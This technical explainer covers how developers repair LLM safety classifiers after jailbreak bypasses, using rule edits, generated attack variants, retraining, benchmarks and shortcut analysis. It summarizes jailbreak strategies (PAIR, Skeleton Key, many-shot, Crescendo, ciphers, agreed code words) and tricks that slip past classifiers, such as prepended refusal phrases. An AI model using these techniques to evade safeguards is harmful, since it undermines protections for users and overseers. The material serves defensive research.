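Even detailed rules leave some cases open. The company reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on public benchmarks and could not settle 41 of them under its own constitution. It decided that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases, but that judgment deserves some caution because the company was grading its own classifier.

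The wording matters even when the rule is clear, because the language model may infer more from a phrase than its writer intended. Developers of classifiers that take policies as input at run time have a related concern, and *AdaGuard* (2026) trains such a classifier on several descriptions of each policy.

#### The edit changes other labels

The service meant its new rule against changing a genuine prescription to block patients who alter the quantity. Read literally, the rule also unintentionally covers a pharmacist who corrects a misspelled name with the doctor's approval and a programmer who asks how to update the quantity field in a pharmacy's database.

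The developer can look for such cases before training. A language model labels the same large sample of requests twice, once under the old rules and once under the new ones. If *y*₁(*x*) and *y*₂(*x*) are the two labels for a text *x*, the developer reads the texts for which

*y*₁(*x*) ≠ *y*₂(*x*)

and decides whether each change was intended. The sample should contain many texts close to the edited rule, because random traffic may include no pharmacists at all. This check finds unintended changes in the labels, but retraining can also change scores for texts whose labels stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tests for individual types of jailbreak, since a new classifier can do better overall and still become much weaker against one of them.

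#### A content rule does not describe a disguise

The rules already prohibited the forgery that bypass B disguised as a "greeting card". If the service rewrote the forgery rule in more detail, the language model would write more requests for forged prescriptions, but nearly all of them would call the document a prescription.

The forms in *D*(rules) come mainly from the transformations. If the service adds a transformation that replaces important words with an agreed code, the regenerated data will contain conversations like bypass B. This can work well, but it changes the pipeline and leaves the specification as it was. Someone also has to recognize the trick and describe it so that software or a language model can apply it to other texts.

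Anthropic's claim that rule edits allow rapid adaptation is therefore most convincing for attacks with new content. If a disguise appears in the classifier's input but the classifier has not been trained to recognize it, the developer needs training examples of that disguise, and the attack that got through is the first one available.

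## Adding the attack and generated variants as labeled examples

The conversation from bypass B is a training example of the disguise that the classifier missed, but the classifier may learn little beyond its exact wording. The developer therefore has a language model write many variants, adds them to *D*(attacks) with the label "harmful" and retrains the classifier.

### From one bypass to a set of examples

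The service first replays the attack to confirm that it works, and reads the answers as well as the scores, because an attack can get past the classifier and still produce nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues automated this check for their tests. One language model translated any disguised answer into plain English, and another compared it with the topics that an unguarded model's answers typically cover. An attack counted as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of those topics, included at least two distinct harmful ones and responded to the original question.

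The service then uses the written rules to label the attack. It removes the disguise and looks for a rule that prohibits the plain request. An elaborate jailbreak that asks only what an abbreviation on a prescription means is harmless under these rules, however suspicious it looks.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor labels examples for its classifier. Its staff write down the boundary between harmful and harmless text before any examples are generated. For gambling, they count a text as harmful if it helps someone bet or cheat, or encourages them to gamble, and as harmless if it discusses gambling as a social problem. The company turns this boundary into instructions for the model that checks the labels. A model asked only whether a text is harmful tends to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling,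 or neither.

Next, a language model generates the variants. Peng and colleagues gave a model one observed attack and a different harmful request. The model summarized the attack's strategy, then used it to write a new attack for the new request. For bypass B, the variants keep the step in which the user and the chatbot agree on a code, but use other code words and ask for other prohibited things, such as help imitating a doctor's signature. If every variant asked for a forged prescription, the classifier could learn to recognize the code only when it hides that request.

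Sangfor uses a different method. From a description of the technique and at least 30 examples, a language model works out a set of transformations, such as replacing modern Chinese with classical Chinese. It then applies one or more of them to a plain request *s* that the staff have already labeled:

*x* = *o*ₖ(… *o*₂(*o*₁(*s*)))

The result *x* keeps the label of *s*, because the transformations are meant to change only the form. The company can use more than 50,000 harmful requests, across ten categories, and 50,000 harmless ones. The new examples can therefore include the disguise with many kinds of content, even if attackers have used it for only one.

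Both methods produce some variants that no longer contain a prohibited request. In one failure that Peng and colleagues print, the language model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but wrote one for a device that warns the neighborhood in an emergency. Labeling this text "harmful" would train the classifier to block requests about emergency planning.

The service can find such failures by giving each variant to a model without safeguards and discarding those that get no harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues filtered their test attacks this way. The answers are also useful for training, because the service's classifier reads requests and answers together. A correctly labeled variant is worth keeping even if the current classifier already catches it.

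Peng and colleagues don't report using such a filter, and their repaired classifier still performed very well. Some wrong labels are evidently tolerable, at least when the harmless test traffic is nothing like the failed variants.

The service then mixes the variants with harmless text. Peng and colleagues used about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, depending on the guarded model, and an equal number of harmless queries from WildChat. Sangfor generates about 4,000 examples for each repair, half of them harmless. When the attack has a new form, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests in the same form, so that the classifier does not treat the form itself as a sign of harm.

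### Training on the new examples

The developer can update the existing classifier or train a new one from the original language model. Peng and colleagues updated theirs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows, and *α* scales the correction. With *r* = 8, as in their experiment, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

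A small correction may also do less damage to what the classifier already knows. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, updated a small classifier on ten types of attack and compared LoRA with training all the weights. With either method, the median detection rate on new attacks of the same type was 100%. To see what the classifier had forgotten, they measured its F1 score on ordinary prompts. With precision *P* (the share of blocked texts that are harmful) and recall *R* (the share of harmful texts that the classifier blocks), this score is

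*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The median was 85% after LoRA and 80% after full training.

Sangfor instead trains a new classifier from the original language model each time, using the examples from all earlier repairs along with the new ones. This takes more computing time, but the old examples help the classifier keep what it learned from them. If a repair goes wrong, the company can go back to the previous version without carrying over any of the damage.

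To limit the growth of the training set, the company runs each newly generated example through the deployed classifier eight times. It keeps every example that the classifier mislabels at least once or labels with low confidence, and a smaller sample of the easy ones.

Easy examples also matter in training. Before its gambling repair, Sangfor's classifier missed most of the harmful requests, so the difficult examples were mostly harmful. A classifier trained only on these difficult examples wrongly blocked 8.8% of the harmless test texts. Adding some easy harmful and harmless examples lowered that rate to 1.5% and also improved detection.

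Finally, the developer resets the threshold. If *s* and *t* are the old score and threshold, and *s*′ is the new score, Peng and colleagues chose the new threshold *t*′ so that the classifier refused as much as before:

share of harmless texts with *s*′(*x*) > *t*′ = share of harmless texts with *s*(*x*) > *t*

They set the threshold on the training data. A classifier usually gives low scores to harmless texts it trained on, so a threshold that suits those texts may be too low for new ones. This may be one reason refusals of WildChat queries still rose slightly in their tests. Setting the threshold on harmless texts kept out of training avoids the problem.

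### When the rules permit the content

Suppose the service tries to repair bypass A by adding attack examples without changing its rules. The examples from the rules label questions about genuine prescriptions "harmless". If the service labels the attack "harmful", the two parts of the training set contradict each other.

If the classifier cannot tell the two groups of examples apart, it learns a compromise, as it does with the inconsistent labels from a vague rule. Let *n*₀ be the number of similar examples labeled "harmless" and *n*₁ the number labeled "harmful". If the classifier gives them all the same score *p*, the binary cross-entropy loss is

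−*n*₁ log *p* − *n*₀ log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = *n*₁/(*n*₀ + *n*₁). With 300 harmless examples from the rules and 100 variants of the attack, the score is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack still gets through. With 900 variants the score is 0.75, and the classifier blocks the attack together with patients who ask about a mistake in the quantity.

Regenerating *D*(rules) could also undo the repair. If the service does this later, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the language model might write 1,000 harmless examples on this subject instead of 300. The score would fall to 900/1,900, or about 0.47, and the bypass would work again even though nobody had changed the attack examples.

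A larger classifier might fit both sets of labels by learning incidental differences in wording between the variants and the harmless examples. An attacker could then bypass it by rewording the request.

The service therefore has to change the rules and regenerate the data before adding the attack. The attack examples may then be unnecessary, since the generated data already covers the request. They are still useful if the language model rarely writes requests like the one that got through.

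Sangfor combines both repairs when it finds a new kind of harmful content. Its staff write a description of the category, including what remains allowed, and supply at least 30 examples. A language model then generates similar examples that fit the description. The description works much like a new entry in a specification, so the examples and the rules agree from the start.

A conflict can also appear later if the service narrows a rule. Some old attack examples may then show permitted requests, but regenerating *D*(rules) does not change their labels. Storing each attack example with the rule it breaks makes it easy to find the labels to recheck.

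### The test with one observed attack per strategy

The main evidence for this kind of repair comes from RapidResponseBench, a benchmark Peng and colleagues built in 2024. It measures how well a defense blocks six attack strategies when given a few successful examples of each. It also tests the defense on an unseen, modified version of each strategy, because real attackers change their methods when a defense improves.

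| Strategy | How the original attack works | What the modified version changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it succeeds | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete instead |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning label instead of a refusal | Also dictates how the answer begins |
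| Many-shot | A long prompt shows many examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves toward the request step by step | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The user writes the request in a simple code | Uses a different code |

The team ran the strategies against 100 harmful requests to get attacks for training, and against two other sets of 100 to test the original and modified versions. They used Llama Guard 2, an openly available classifier from Meta, to guard three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). The classifier read only the requests. For each strategy, a language model tried 1,000 times to write variants.

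Llama Guard 2 easily caught the many-shot attack in its usual form. To get past it, the team added notes to the prompt claiming that the messages were safe. US and UK government testers found a similar weakness in Anthropic's early classifier.

After the team observed one attack per strategy, fine-tuning the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the modified ones. If half the attacks of each kind had succeeded before fine-tuning, about 0.2% of the original kind and 3.2% of the modified kind would succeed afterward. Varied examples worked much better than repeated copies of the observed attacks.

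The team compared this with two simpler filters. The first blocked any request that matched at least one regular expression (a text search pattern) from a set that a language model wrote to match the attacks and their variants. The model had up to five tries at each pattern and got feedback if the pattern missed the attack or matched a harmless query. The second filter used an embedding model and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to separate attacks from harmless queries.

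After one example of each original strategy, the regular expressions cut those strategies' attack success rate more than fifteenfold. On the modified attacks, however, both filters lost much more of their effectiveness than the fine-tuned classifier did. A regular expression depends on particular strings, which an attacker can change. The fine-tuned classifier probably did better because it started from a language model that could already recognize harmful requests in many wordings. Peng and colleagues also tested a classifier that is given similar attacks in its prompt, without retraining, and it also kept more of its effectiveness on modified attacks than the two filters did.

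With fine-tuning, using the strongest model to write the variants led to an attack success rate about 40% lower than using the weakest, although a stronger model did not always give better results. The other defenses gained little from a stronger model.

The small increase in refusals is less certain than the drop in successful attacks. The harmless queries used for training and for measuring refusals both came from WildChat, and the team acknowledges that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. WildChat also contains few harmless users who write in ciphers or ask for help with half-finished programs, the users such a repair is most likely to affect.

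### Writing attacks from descriptions

Automated red teaming can start from a written description of a technique instead of an observed attack, so the developer can train against attacks that nobody has yet tried on the system.

For their prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques to a helpful-only model and asked it to write new attacks. The prohibited requests came from the synthetic data, so the written rules still determined the content. For long prompts and conversations with several turns, the model wrote a template that further calls to the model filled in.

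Inventing attacks covers more techniques than imitating one bypass, but the developer has less reason to trust each example. An observed attack has succeeded at least once, whereas an invented one may be too garbled for any model to answer. The team left this data out of its later classifiers because the pipeline's supposedly harmless examples were borderline. A classifier trained on borderline requests labeled "harmless" learns to let similar requests through.

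The team deliberately favored robustness when building the prototype, so its high refusal rate does not show that automated red teaming causes refusals. Anthropic has not given up on the method. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed it among the ways future classifiers could get better training data.

For a single repair, variants of the observed attack are the safer choice, because the developer can compare each one with an attack that worked. Descriptions are more useful for techniques that researchers have published but attackers have not yet used against the system.

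### Evidence that learning from attacks may not carry over

Sharma and colleagues first tried to train the guarded model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, the training did not reliably generalize to new settings. For example, training on attacks in ordinary text did not reliably protect the model when the request involved code. This was one reason the team started to work on classifiers.

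The result is a reason for caution, but it does not show that attack examples fail to improve a classifier. The guarded model has to learn to refuse while still answering every kind of harmless request, and its training covers far more than this one decision, whereas a classifier only has to give a score. The team also published no figures for these experiments, so the size of the failure is unknown.

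RapidResponseBench includes a similar change of setting, in the opposite direction. The original ReNeLLM attacks put the request inside a table or a Python program, and the modified ones put it inside a paragraph. The fine-tuned classifier did well on modified attacks overall, but that result is an average over six strategies, so it could still have done poorly on one of them. A developer who repairs a classifier with attacks in prose should test it on code before assuming the repair works there.

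Anthropic seems to train its classifiers on attacks by people. Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs only on exchanges from attackers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that other attackers' exchanges were used. They do not report how many of those exchanges they used or how much these examples helped.

The test is stricter if no attacker's prompts appear in both the training data and the test. One person often sends dozens of versions of the same attack, and if some of them were in the training data, the classifier could recognize the rest by their wording. The same applies to generated variants, so the service should keep all variants of bypass B out of the test that measures how well the classifier catches new attacks.

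Developers can use known attacks to set a classifier's threshold as well as to train it. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in one of their systems so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal testing.

### Repairing the same classifier again and again

A deployed classifier needs to be updated more than once. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of labeled data and followed it over the next nine months. Its error rates stayed fairly low but rose as attacks changed. They propose regularly retraining the classifier on new texts that it has labeled itself, which works because attacks usually change slowly.

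Training the classifier on its own labels is unlikely to repair a sudden bypass. The attack got through because its score was below the threshold, so the classifier would label it "harmless", and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. The correct label has to come from a person or another model.

Yang and colleagues built a system that automatically searches for new attacks by looking for prompts unlike its training data, then updates the classifier on them one at a time. In a simulation with ten types of attack, it typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate, while Llama Guard needed four. Fixed templates were the easiest to learn. Requests in Base64, a common text encoding, or in Zulu took longer.

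These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. Every update was an attack labeled "harmful", and the harmless prompts in the tests were all in ordinary language. A classifier that blocked all Zulu, including harmless questions, would have got a perfect score on the Zulu attacks.

A search for unusual prompts is also bad at finding new content in ordinary-looking prompts. Ming and colleagues ran this system on six kinds of bypass seen in Sangfor's traffic. It never picked up two of them, which were both misinformation in plain language, so it never learned to block them.

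Sangfor looks for new content by meaning instead. It calculates how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples:

novelty(*x*) = (1/10) Σᵢ (1 − similarity(*x*, *x*ᵢ)), summed over *i* = 1, …, 10

The software groups the most distant conversations by subject, and the staff review any group with at least 30 members. The company relies on its staff to collect new disguises from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

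Between April and June 2026, Sangfor used this process to update a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. The company's results for six of the repairs, in the order in which it made them, were:

| Bypass | What was new | F1 score before the repair | F1 score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Form | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False territorial claims | Content | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Content | 70.0 | 99.2 |
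| Help with gambling | Content | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | Form | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | Form | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The earlier repairs still worked after the sixth repair. The classifier still scored 96.2 on classical Chinese, and its results on six general safety benchmarks had changed little since the first version. These are the company's own figures, and the test texts came mostly from the same customer traffic as the bypasses. The classifier also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it could not learn to detect a conversation like bypass B, in which the code and the request come in separate turns.

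The automated process fixed 14 of the 15 bypasses that needed a repair in those two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, and after two failed attempts the company handed the repair to its staff.

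## Memorizing the attack and how matched harmless examples prevent it

Suppose the health service adds 1,000 variants of bypass B to its training data, all labeled "harmful". The prohibited requests vary, but in every variant the user first agrees on code words with the chatbot. The classifier can label all 1,000 correctly by detecting the agreement and ignoring the request. The training loss does not penalize this, because it depends only on how well the scores match the labels.

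Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It can be a template, an encoding, a phrase or the place in the text where the request appears. A classifier that uses code words as a shortcut makes two kinds of error:

| | With code words | In another form |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a forged prescription | Blocks it, correctly | Lets it through, wrongly |
| Harmless question | Blocks it, wrongly | Lets it through, correctly |

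The repaired classifier allows a forgery request hidden in a short story, but blocks a patient who shares a tablet with her children and asks the chatbot to call her antidepressant "vitamins". If the service tests the repair only on more variants of bypass B, it misses both errors and records a perfect score.

### Shortcuts in existing classifiers

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) studied classifiers that detect prompt injection, an attack that inserts new instructions into the text a model reads. The study identified words much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, such as "ignore", and used a language model to write 339 harmless sentences containing one to three of them. All four open-source classifiers tested got less than 60% of these sentences right, when guessing would get 50%. One classifier flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

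*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains how training data can cause this in AI agents, which are models that use tools. It reports that datasets for teaching agents to resist prompt injection contain many attacks with words like "override" but few harmless texts with them. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the text and more often involve security tasks, such as checking a user's identity. A model can reduce its loss by learning the word, the position or the topic. It then misses attacks without these features and refuses harmless text that has them.

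*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests classifiers for shortcuts by showing them a prompt one-tenth at a time. The scores of several widely used classifiers often jumped when a short, suspicious-looking fragment appeared. A jump can be correct, since a few words can settle what a request is for. However, several classifiers also became much less accurate when the decisive words came early in a long text, even though the position of those words did not change the request.

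Li and Liu looked for shortcuts in their own classifier by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged was a shortcut. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and added the texts to the training data. The new classifier averaged more than 83% across attacks, ordinary text and the sentences with trigger words. The result on the trigger-word sentences may be somewhat inflated, because the same language model wrote both those sentences and the new training texts.

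*CAPTURE* (2025) describes a similar method for specific applications, such as a programming assistant. Its harmless training prompts combine trigger words with an instruction that suits the application.

To check whether the classifier flags code words, the health service can submit harmless conversations that use them and see whether their scores have risen since the repair. Testing single tokens would not reveal this, because agreeing on a code word takes at least a sentence.

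### How many harmless examples it takes

Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful and 90,000 harmless texts, none of which use the attack's template. The developer adds *a* = 1,000 harmful texts in the template and *b* harmless ones. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the template points to harm:

LR = P(template | harmful) / P(template | harmless) = [*a* / (10,000 + *a*)] / [*b* / (90,000 + *b*)]

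| Harmless texts added in the template | Harmful texts that use it | Harmless texts that use it | Likelihood ratio | Texts in the template that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0% | Infinite | 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 8.3 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1 | 10% |

Without matched harmless examples, every training text in the template is harmful, so the template perfectly predicts the label. Adding 1,000 matched harmless examples means that half the texts in the template are harmful, still far more than the roughly 11% in the whole training set. With 9,000, the harmful share is 10% both inside and outside the template, so the template no longer helps the classifier predict the label.

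In general, the ratio is 1 when the new texts have the same balance of labels as the original training set. A developer whose dataset is 35% harmful, as HaloGuard's is, needs just under two harmless texts for each attack. Sangfor's batches are half harmful and half harmless, which is enough if the rest of its data is also evenly split.

The developer could also write only 1,000 harmless texts and count each one nine times in the loss. This gives the same ratio, but the classifier may memorize those 1,000 texts and still block other harmless texts that use the template.

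The balance also has to hold within each topic. If the 9,000 harmless conversations use code words only to talk about recipes, the overall ratio is 1. Among conversations about medicines, however, code words still appear only in attacks. The classifier can learn to block the combination, and the patient with the "vitamins" still gets no answer. For every topic *c*, the developer therefore wants

P(template | harmful, *c*) = P(template | harmless, *c*)

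Bringing the ratio down to 1 discards real evidence of an attack if honest users rarely write in this form. If 100 of the 120 conversations with code words each month are attacks, blocking them all stops 100 attacks and refuses 20 harmless users. A developer who accepts this is in effect adopting a rule about form. The benefit may not last, though, because attackers can switch to another disguise. The harmless users would still be refused.

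### Repeated and varied attack examples

Matched harmless examples show the classifier that an attack's form alone is not harmful. To recognize a reworded attack, the classifier also needs to learn which parts can change. If it sees a single attack 1,000 times, every detail predicts the label equally well, including the name of the drug and the user's greeting. Varied examples change these details but keep the same strategy and still contain a prohibited request.

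The clearest evidence that variety matters comes from an experiment Peng and colleagues ran on their benchmark. They gave the classifier one observed attack per strategy and changed only how many variants a language model tried to write. When there were fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the dataset the same size. The average attack success rate fell from 12% with only copies of the observed attacks to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy.

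Since the amount of attack data was the same, the roughly ninefold improvement must come from the variety of the examples. Attack success rates only about halved for the simpler filters (the text patterns and the embedding method), perhaps because they have less capacity to learn what the variants have in common.

The variants still share the attack's form, and all are labeled "harmful". They can teach the classifier to recognize a cipher attack in many wordings, but they can't teach it that some people use ciphers innocently.

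Question-answering researchers ran into similar problems before safeguard classifiers for chatbots existed. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) retrained a model on passages that ended with a misleading sentence. The model learned to handle these passages but did badly again when they put the sentence at the beginning and changed its false answers, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence.

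In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained models on a few examples from difficult test sets. Some of the test sets then became easy, but others stayed hard. A quick improvement can mean that the original training data merely lacked such examples, or that the new examples contain a pattern that is easy to exploit.

Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned people to write either ordinary questions or questions designed to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a broad range of questions from other sources. Question answering is a different task from safety classification, but the result is a reason to check a repaired classifier on ordinary text as well as on attacks.

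### Turning the attack's form into a transformation

The developer can get varied attacks and matched harmless examples from one procedure. The developer turns the attack's form into a transformation *T*, as Sangfor does, then applies *T* to a random tenth of the existing training texts and adds the results with their original labels:

*D*′ = *D* ∪ {(*T*(*x*), *y*)}

With 10,000 harmful and 90,000 harmless texts, this adds 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless texts in the new form, so the likelihood ratio is 1 without further adjustment. The ratio is also close to 1 within every topic that has enough examples, because the developer chooses the texts at random.

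This method combines the two repairs. It takes the form from an observed attack and can take the content and labels from data that a language model generated from the written rules. For bypass B, the service would replace important words with an agreed code in both requests for forged prescriptions and questions about side effects, lost prescriptions and appointments. The classifier would have to work out what the code words mean.

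Sharma and colleagues found that more transformations generally help. They used a quarter of their full training data and compared how many attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-positive rate, so the classifiers did not catch more attacks only by blocking more of everything. The experiment does not show how much adding one particular transformation helps after a bypass.

Sangfor has tried that in production. Ming and colleagues describe two checks on each batch of transformed examples. The new form must appear with all ten categories of harmful content, and 20–30% of the harmless examples must be close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. If a batch fails either check, the software generates the missing examples.

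The company's role-play repair shows how harmless examples can reduce false positives. The classifier it had deployed in March 2026 caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play texts in the test, but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. It had in effect learned that role-play was harmful. The repaired classifier caught 97.7% of the harmful texts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Measuring only the attack success rate would have hidden this improvement, because that rate barely changed.

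The matched examples may not account for all of the improvement. After its usual training, the company added a second stage that focused on the remaining errors, and this stage raised the F1 score on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. The company did not test a version without harmless role-play examples.

Transforming an example helps only if its label remains correct. When Sangfor rewrote requests in classical Chinese, it used literary or academic framing sparingly, because too much could remove the harmful intent. It also discarded harmful examples that a reader could take for an innocent discussion of history.

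Sharma and colleagues warn that training on low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse, but they did not publish a measurement of this effect. One likely cause is that failed variants strengthen the shortcut. If 300 of the 1,000 attacks no longer contain a prohibited request but are still labeled "harmful", the classifier can learn that label mainly from their form. With 1,000 matched harmless examples, 300 of the 1,300 harmless texts in that form, or 23%, have the wrong label. With 9,000, the share is about 3%. Adding harmless examples therefore lowers the share of wrong labels, but removing the failed variants is better.

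### Learning the generator's style

Editing the rules does not make the classifier depend on one observed attack, but the generated data can contain other shortcuts. Language models tend to repeat certain wording and structure, and if a pattern occurs mostly with one label, the classifier can learn the pattern instead of the rule.

For example, many developers use a model with safety training to write harmless answers to dangerous requests, and a model without it to write harmful ones. The model with safety training mostly refuses, so refusal phrases become a sign that an answer is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for safeguard classifiers, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "harmless". The likelihood ratio for these refusals is therefore zero, whereas it is infinite for an attack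 template that appears only in harmful texts.

The team then added short refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing anything else. For 37.7% of the harmful answers in the test, at least one of three phrases at the start made WildGuard, a classifier trained on this data, change its verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". Three unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%. Classifiers from other developers had the same problem, and smaller models in a family were usually more vulnerable.

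Two classifiers trained on data from another collection, Aegis2, changed their verdict for only about 5% of the answers, close to their rate for the unrelated sentences. Aegis2 includes an added set of 5,200 harmless answers that also explain dangers, offer alternatives or steer the conversation elsewhere. The comparison suggests that more varied harmless answers help, but it does not prove this because the classifiers also differ in other ways. The likelihood ratio suggests that including harmful answers that contain refusal phrases would be a more direct remedy.

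Sharma and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having one model write both harmful and harmless answers. Sangfor uses three language models, partly to make the examples more diverse. The pool of ordinary harmless text may still cause trouble, because people wrote the queries in Anthropic's pool. If language models write nearly all the harmful examples, the classifier could learn that text in a human style is harmless, which would help human attackers. This risk is plausible but unproven, and it is one reason to include attacks written by people even when the rules already cover their content.

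A developer can measure how recognizable the sources are. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, 11 of which contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A small classifier that read a language model's internal activations identified a text's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. A classifier trained to detect attacks could therefore often label a text correctly by recognizing its source.

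Fomin measured how much this mattered by comparing two tests using AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he kept a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912, which means the classifier ranked about 9% of attack-harmless pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%.

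He also looked for the features responsible. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the data, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. If the value is close to zero or negative, the feature's importance depends on one dataset, which is a sign of a shortcut. In the models he tested, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts. The developer of a repaired classifier could treat the new batch of attacks as one of the datasets and look for features that matter only when that batch is present.

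Neither balancing the two labels across the whole collection nor giving some examples more weight closed the gap. This is unsurprising when many sources have only one label, but Fomin also found a large gap for datasets that had both labels. Matching the labels within each source therefore does not guarantee that the classifier will recognize attacks from elsewhere.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

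A repair can also damage what the classifier has already learned. If the developer updates the classifier only on the new batch, the training loss does not penalize changes to its scores on old examples. Researchers call the resulting decline in ability catastrophic forgetting. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), citing earlier research, describes it as a weakness of updating one classifier for every new threat.

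The evidence on safeguard classifiers is more encouraging, though limited. Yang and colleagues updated one classifier on ten types of attack in a row, without resetting it, and concluded that it kept what it had learned. However, they describe testing it after each update on the attack it had just learned. This shows that the classifier could keep learning, but measuring forgetting requires retesting it on earlier attacks.

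Sangfor retrains on the accumulated data for each repair, and the F1 score on classical Chinese stayed between 95.2 and 96.7 through all six. The company deploys a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the software generates new examples. In the remaining cases, the classifier goes through the second training stage.

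The company compares each version only with the one before it, so the first repair could lose 5 points in each of the five later rounds, 25 in total, without exceeding the 5-point limit. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

The rule also covers only the threats that the company has already repaired. After the gambling repair, the score on a general moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 77.0 after the next repair. In the role-play repair, the second training stage raised the scores on all five threats learned so far but lowered the score on mathematical notation, which was not yet in the training data, from 73.2 to 68.7. This is only one case, but it would be expected if the classifier had learned the known attacks more closely at the expense of unfamiliar ones.

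## Making either repair without retraining

A trained classifier learns the rules from its examples and does not read them afterward, so an edited rule has no effect until the developer has trained a new version. Other classifiers read the rules, or a few labeled attacks, together with each text they judge. If *θ* is the classifier's weights, *P* the written policy and *E* the labeled examples in the prompt, the score of a text *x* is

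*s*(*x*; *θ*, *P*, *E*)

The developer can edit the written rules *P* or the attack examples *E* as ordinary text, without retraining the classifier's weights *θ*. The classifier applies the new version to the next request.

For bypass A, the health service would add to *P* the rule against changing an issued prescription, along with its allowed neighbor. For bypass B, it would add the coded conversation to *E* with the label "harmful". The weights stay the same, so the classifier keeps its training on earlier attacks, and the service can undo a bad repair by deleting the new text.

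### Policies in the prompt

In October 2025 OpenAI released two openly available classifiers of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies a policy and a text, which can be a request, an answer or a whole conversation. The classifier reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict that the developer can check against the reasoning. The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

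OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy prompt with instructions, definitions, criteria for prohibited and allowed content, and four to six short labeled examples near the boundary. Developers can therefore make both repairs in the same prompt. The guide advises them to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule takes priority when two conflict.

The developer can also ask the model to name the rule that a text breaks. This helps to show whether a wrong verdict comes from a missing rule or a misread one. The reasoning is only a clue, however, because it can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy, as OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns. The same report gives these scores, in percent:

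| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

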